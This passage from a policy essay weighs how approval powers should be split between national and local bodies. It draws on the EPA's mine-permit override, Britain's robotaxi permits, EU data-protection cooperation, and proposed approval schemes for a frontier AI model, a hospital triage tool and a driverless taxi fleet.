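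The majority accepted that without a federal check, companies could play states off against one another. The mine was the region's largest employer, with 360 full-time workers, according to CP&DR, a California planning newsletter. Alaskan officials openly said they wanted to support the mine. The Native village of Kivalina backed the EPA in court, while the regional Native corporation opposed the agency.

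This kind of override corrects lax permits but not wrongful refusals. It also depends on the central agency's willingness to act, and CP&DR suggested that the ruling might change little because the EPA had retreated from enforcement. There seems to be no count of how often the EPA has used the power since, and a count would not include permits that states tightened to avoid an order.

### Local consent inside a national permit

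Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a national body grants permits for driverless taxis, but English cities can veto them. Companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guide for local bodies, describes the likely steps.

1. The company discusses its plans with the local taxi licensing authority. These talks are voluntary and have no time limit.
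2. The company applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which acts for the transport secretary. A separate national agency assesses whether the car can drive itself safely.
3. The DVSA asks the local authority for consent. The authority has six weeks to say yes or no, and a refusal ends the application. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.
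4. If the authority consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit, and it monitors the service afterwards.

The act sets no criteria for consent and gives no specific right of appeal against a refusal. The authority can't attach conditions to its consent, so it has to negotiate them before the formal request arrives. The DVSA can later change, suspend or withdraw a permit on safety grounds without the authority's agreement, though it must consider the authority's views.

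Connick (2026), a transport official, defended this division of work in a letter to the London Assembly, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*. Connick argued that a national permit keeps safety standards the same everywhere, while local authorities consider the effects on their own streets. The London Assembly Transport Committee disagrees. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), it asks the government to give the licensing power to Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority.

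London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants a cap on the number of robotaxis and more power than just to approve or refuse them, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Transport for London (TfL) may already have part of what he wants, because a company needs local consent again to add cars to its permit. TfL could accept a small fleet and refuse to let it grow, but it would have to do this company by company and give reasons each time.

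Nobody can yet say how well the system works. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve had launched under ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver. TfL had approved up to 15 of these cars for a year's trial, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

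### A lead authority that its peers can overrule

Under the EU's data protection law, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main base. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national authorities makes a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority.

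In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for not telling people clearly how it used their data. Eight other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board told Ireland to reconsider the amount. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million.

This system deals with punishment, but Europe could use the same method to approve AI products in advance. One country would assess the triage tool, and the others could object before the approval took effect, so companies would gain less by applying to the most lenient authority. The main drawback is delay, because the others can't object until the lead authority writes a draft decision. WhatsApp's case took two years and nine months. In 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for these investigations, but they won't apply until 2027. The case also shows only that the other authorities could impose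 their view, not that the larger fine was right.

### What goes wrong when two levels share a decision

Any boundary between two approvers gives someone a reason to dispute it, as India's builders did. The EU's division of AI supervision could cause similar disputes because it depends partly on who developed the underlying model, and two companies may both have worked on it. Naming a default approver for disputed cases would at least let work continue in the meantime.

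Shared approval can also lead two bodies to check the same thing. To prevent this, British guidance states that local authorities needn't assess a car's driving. The London committee still questioned operators' safety claims because the evidence comes from American cities. That worry is reasonable, but if TfL acted on it, it could end up repeating the national test. TfL could instead list the junctions and situations that concern it and ask the national agency to test those. techUK, a trade association, argues that local consent works best when aligned with the national framework.

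Each level can blame the other for a delay. The government had promised robotaxis in London by spring 2026. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) reports that anonymous sources blamed Transport for London (TfL) for not producing its guidelines, but he also found infighting at TfL and limits in the technology. By November there were still no guidelines and no national permit, according to Auto Express's *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. A public log showing which body has each application, and since when, would help voters see who is responsible.

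Local bodies may also hold powers that they lack the staff to use. Mississippi and Georgia had full authority over their licences but too few trained people. Under Britain's six-week limit, a council with nobody free to write a reasoned refusal will consent by default. If silence meant refusal, the same council would block every service. Fees can help pay for staff, and Georgia raised its inspection fees after the critical audit. According to Digital Policy Alert, the British government has the power to charge fees for driverless permits but has decided not to use it yet.

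### Allocating the release of a frontier model

A frontier model's release can affect people worldwide, so an international approver would be the best match, but none exists. The decision depends mainly on expert testing, and local knowledge adds little. A hospital knows which of its computers run old software, for example, but this helps it prepare for the release and is little help in deciding whether to allow it.

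A national approver is therefore the best available choice if it publishes its criteria and reasons and a court can review its decisions quickly. Whether the danger is great enough to require approval at all is a matter of judgement.

The number of approvals should depend on how long a mistake would last. If one model in ten is dangerous and the reviewers are as accurate as the pair described earlier, requiring a second approval is worthwhile only when a wrong approval does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. For example, if refusing a good model loses 60 units of benefit (an invented figure), a wrong approval must do more than 540 units of harm to justify the second approval.

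Publishing a model's weights justifies a second approval because the developer can't withdraw them later. Suppose a dangerous model does 2 units of harm a day. If the developer hosts it and withdraws it after 10 days, the total harm is 20 units, so one approval is enough. If the developer publishes the weights and people misuse them for 1,000 days, the total is 2,000 units. The second approval could come from an allied country's institute that runs its own tests.

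New models arrive every few months, so the law should set the general standard and let the approver choose the tests. States could still regulate how people use a model and require more incident reporting than the federal minimum, but they could not veto its release.

### Allocating a triage tool in one hospital network

Suppose a network with one teaching hospital and ten rural clinics wants to use the triage tool. The tool would affect almost only the network's own patients. A national regulator can test the tool on many more patients than the network has, including children, but the network knows who is on duty at night. Central approval of the product, followed by local approval of its use, fits this case well.

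The regulator would set a maximum rate of missed emergencies and approve the company's plan for retraining the tool each winter. The network would then decide whether to approve the tool at each site, according to staffing. Setting the maximum rate requires judgement, because a tool that misses fewer emergencies will usually raise more false alarms.

The clinics would need to combine their results, since each has too few cases to test the tool alone. If the tool catches 60% of sepsis cases, the margin of error on that figure is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n), where n is the number of cases. The margin is about 21 percentage points for one clinic with 20 cases, and about 7 for ten such clinics with 200 cases combined. Poor performance at one clinic might not show in the combined figure, so each clinic should also report every emergency the tool missed.

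Emergency patients rarely choose their hospital, and the network may already have paid for the tool, so someone outside the purchasing department should approve its use and send written reasons to the regulator. The regulator could take approval power back from a careless network. It could also read the reports of missed emergencies each month, because an audit every five years would be too slow for software that changes every winter.

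Wrongly approving the tool could kill a child, and wrongly refusing it could leave a sick patient waiting behind healthier ones. The network can switch the tool off the same day, so it could start using it at one site, with a nurse confirming every ranking.

### Allocating a driverless taxi fleet in one city

Crashes, blocked streets and lost driving jobs mostly affect the city where self-driving taxis operate. But the same software drives the cars everywhere, so a fault in one city can appear in others. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because of a software fault that could let them enter closed motorway construction zones. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in California. The state banned Waymo from its freeways six days later, and the company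 then chose to stop using freeways across the country. California's order couldn't protect passengers in Arizona, so a national body should be able to stop faulty software everywhere.

A national body is also best placed to judge how well the cars drive, because no single city has enough crashes to measure it. The city knows which streets its fire engines use and where one stopped car would hold up several buses. So the national body should approve the car, and the city should approve the service.

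Britain's system is close to this, but letting the city say only yes or no makes poor use of what it knows. The city could do more with the power to set conditions, such as the number of cars, the pick-up points and the streets to avoid. It could also have the power to suspend a service for a few days while the national agency investigates. Voters could then hold the mayor responsible for how the service uses the streets, and the minister for the cars themselves.

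The harm from a wrong refusal depends on how safe the cars are. Auto Express reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles. If that held in London, keeping the cars out would mean 82 more injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If the true reduction there were 10%, it would mean 10 more. Any estimate for London is a judgement until the cars have driven there without a human at the wheel.

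Starting with about 15 cars would limit the harm from a wrong approval. The software may change every few weeks, so the national agency should review important updates. The city could review its conditions once a year. If the city doesn't reply in time, its silence could count as consent to a small trial but not to a larger fleet.

In the table, J marks the steps that depend mainly on judgement.

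| | Frontier model | Triage tool | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where effects fall | Worldwide | The network's patients | Mostly the city, but software faults spread |
| Where the knowledge lies | Developers and expert testers | Regulator for accuracy, network for staffing | National agency for driving, city for streets |
| Who must answer | National government (J) | Regulator and network | Minister and mayor |
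| Cost of a wrong approval | Lasting if the weights are public (J) | Possible deaths, but easy to switch off | Injuries and blocked streets, but a small fleet limits them |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | Lost benefits, including for defenders (J) | Sick patients may wait longer | Depends on how safe the cars are locally (J) |
| Speed of change | New model every few months | Retraining each winter | Frequent software updates |
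| Allocation | National approval, with a second for published weights (J) | National approval of the tool, local approval of each site | National approval of the car, city conditions on the service (J) |

Trials can replace some of these judgements with evidence. A year of driverless taxis in one part of London would show how often they block a bus. Londoners would still have to decide how many delayed buses they would accept to prevent one injury.
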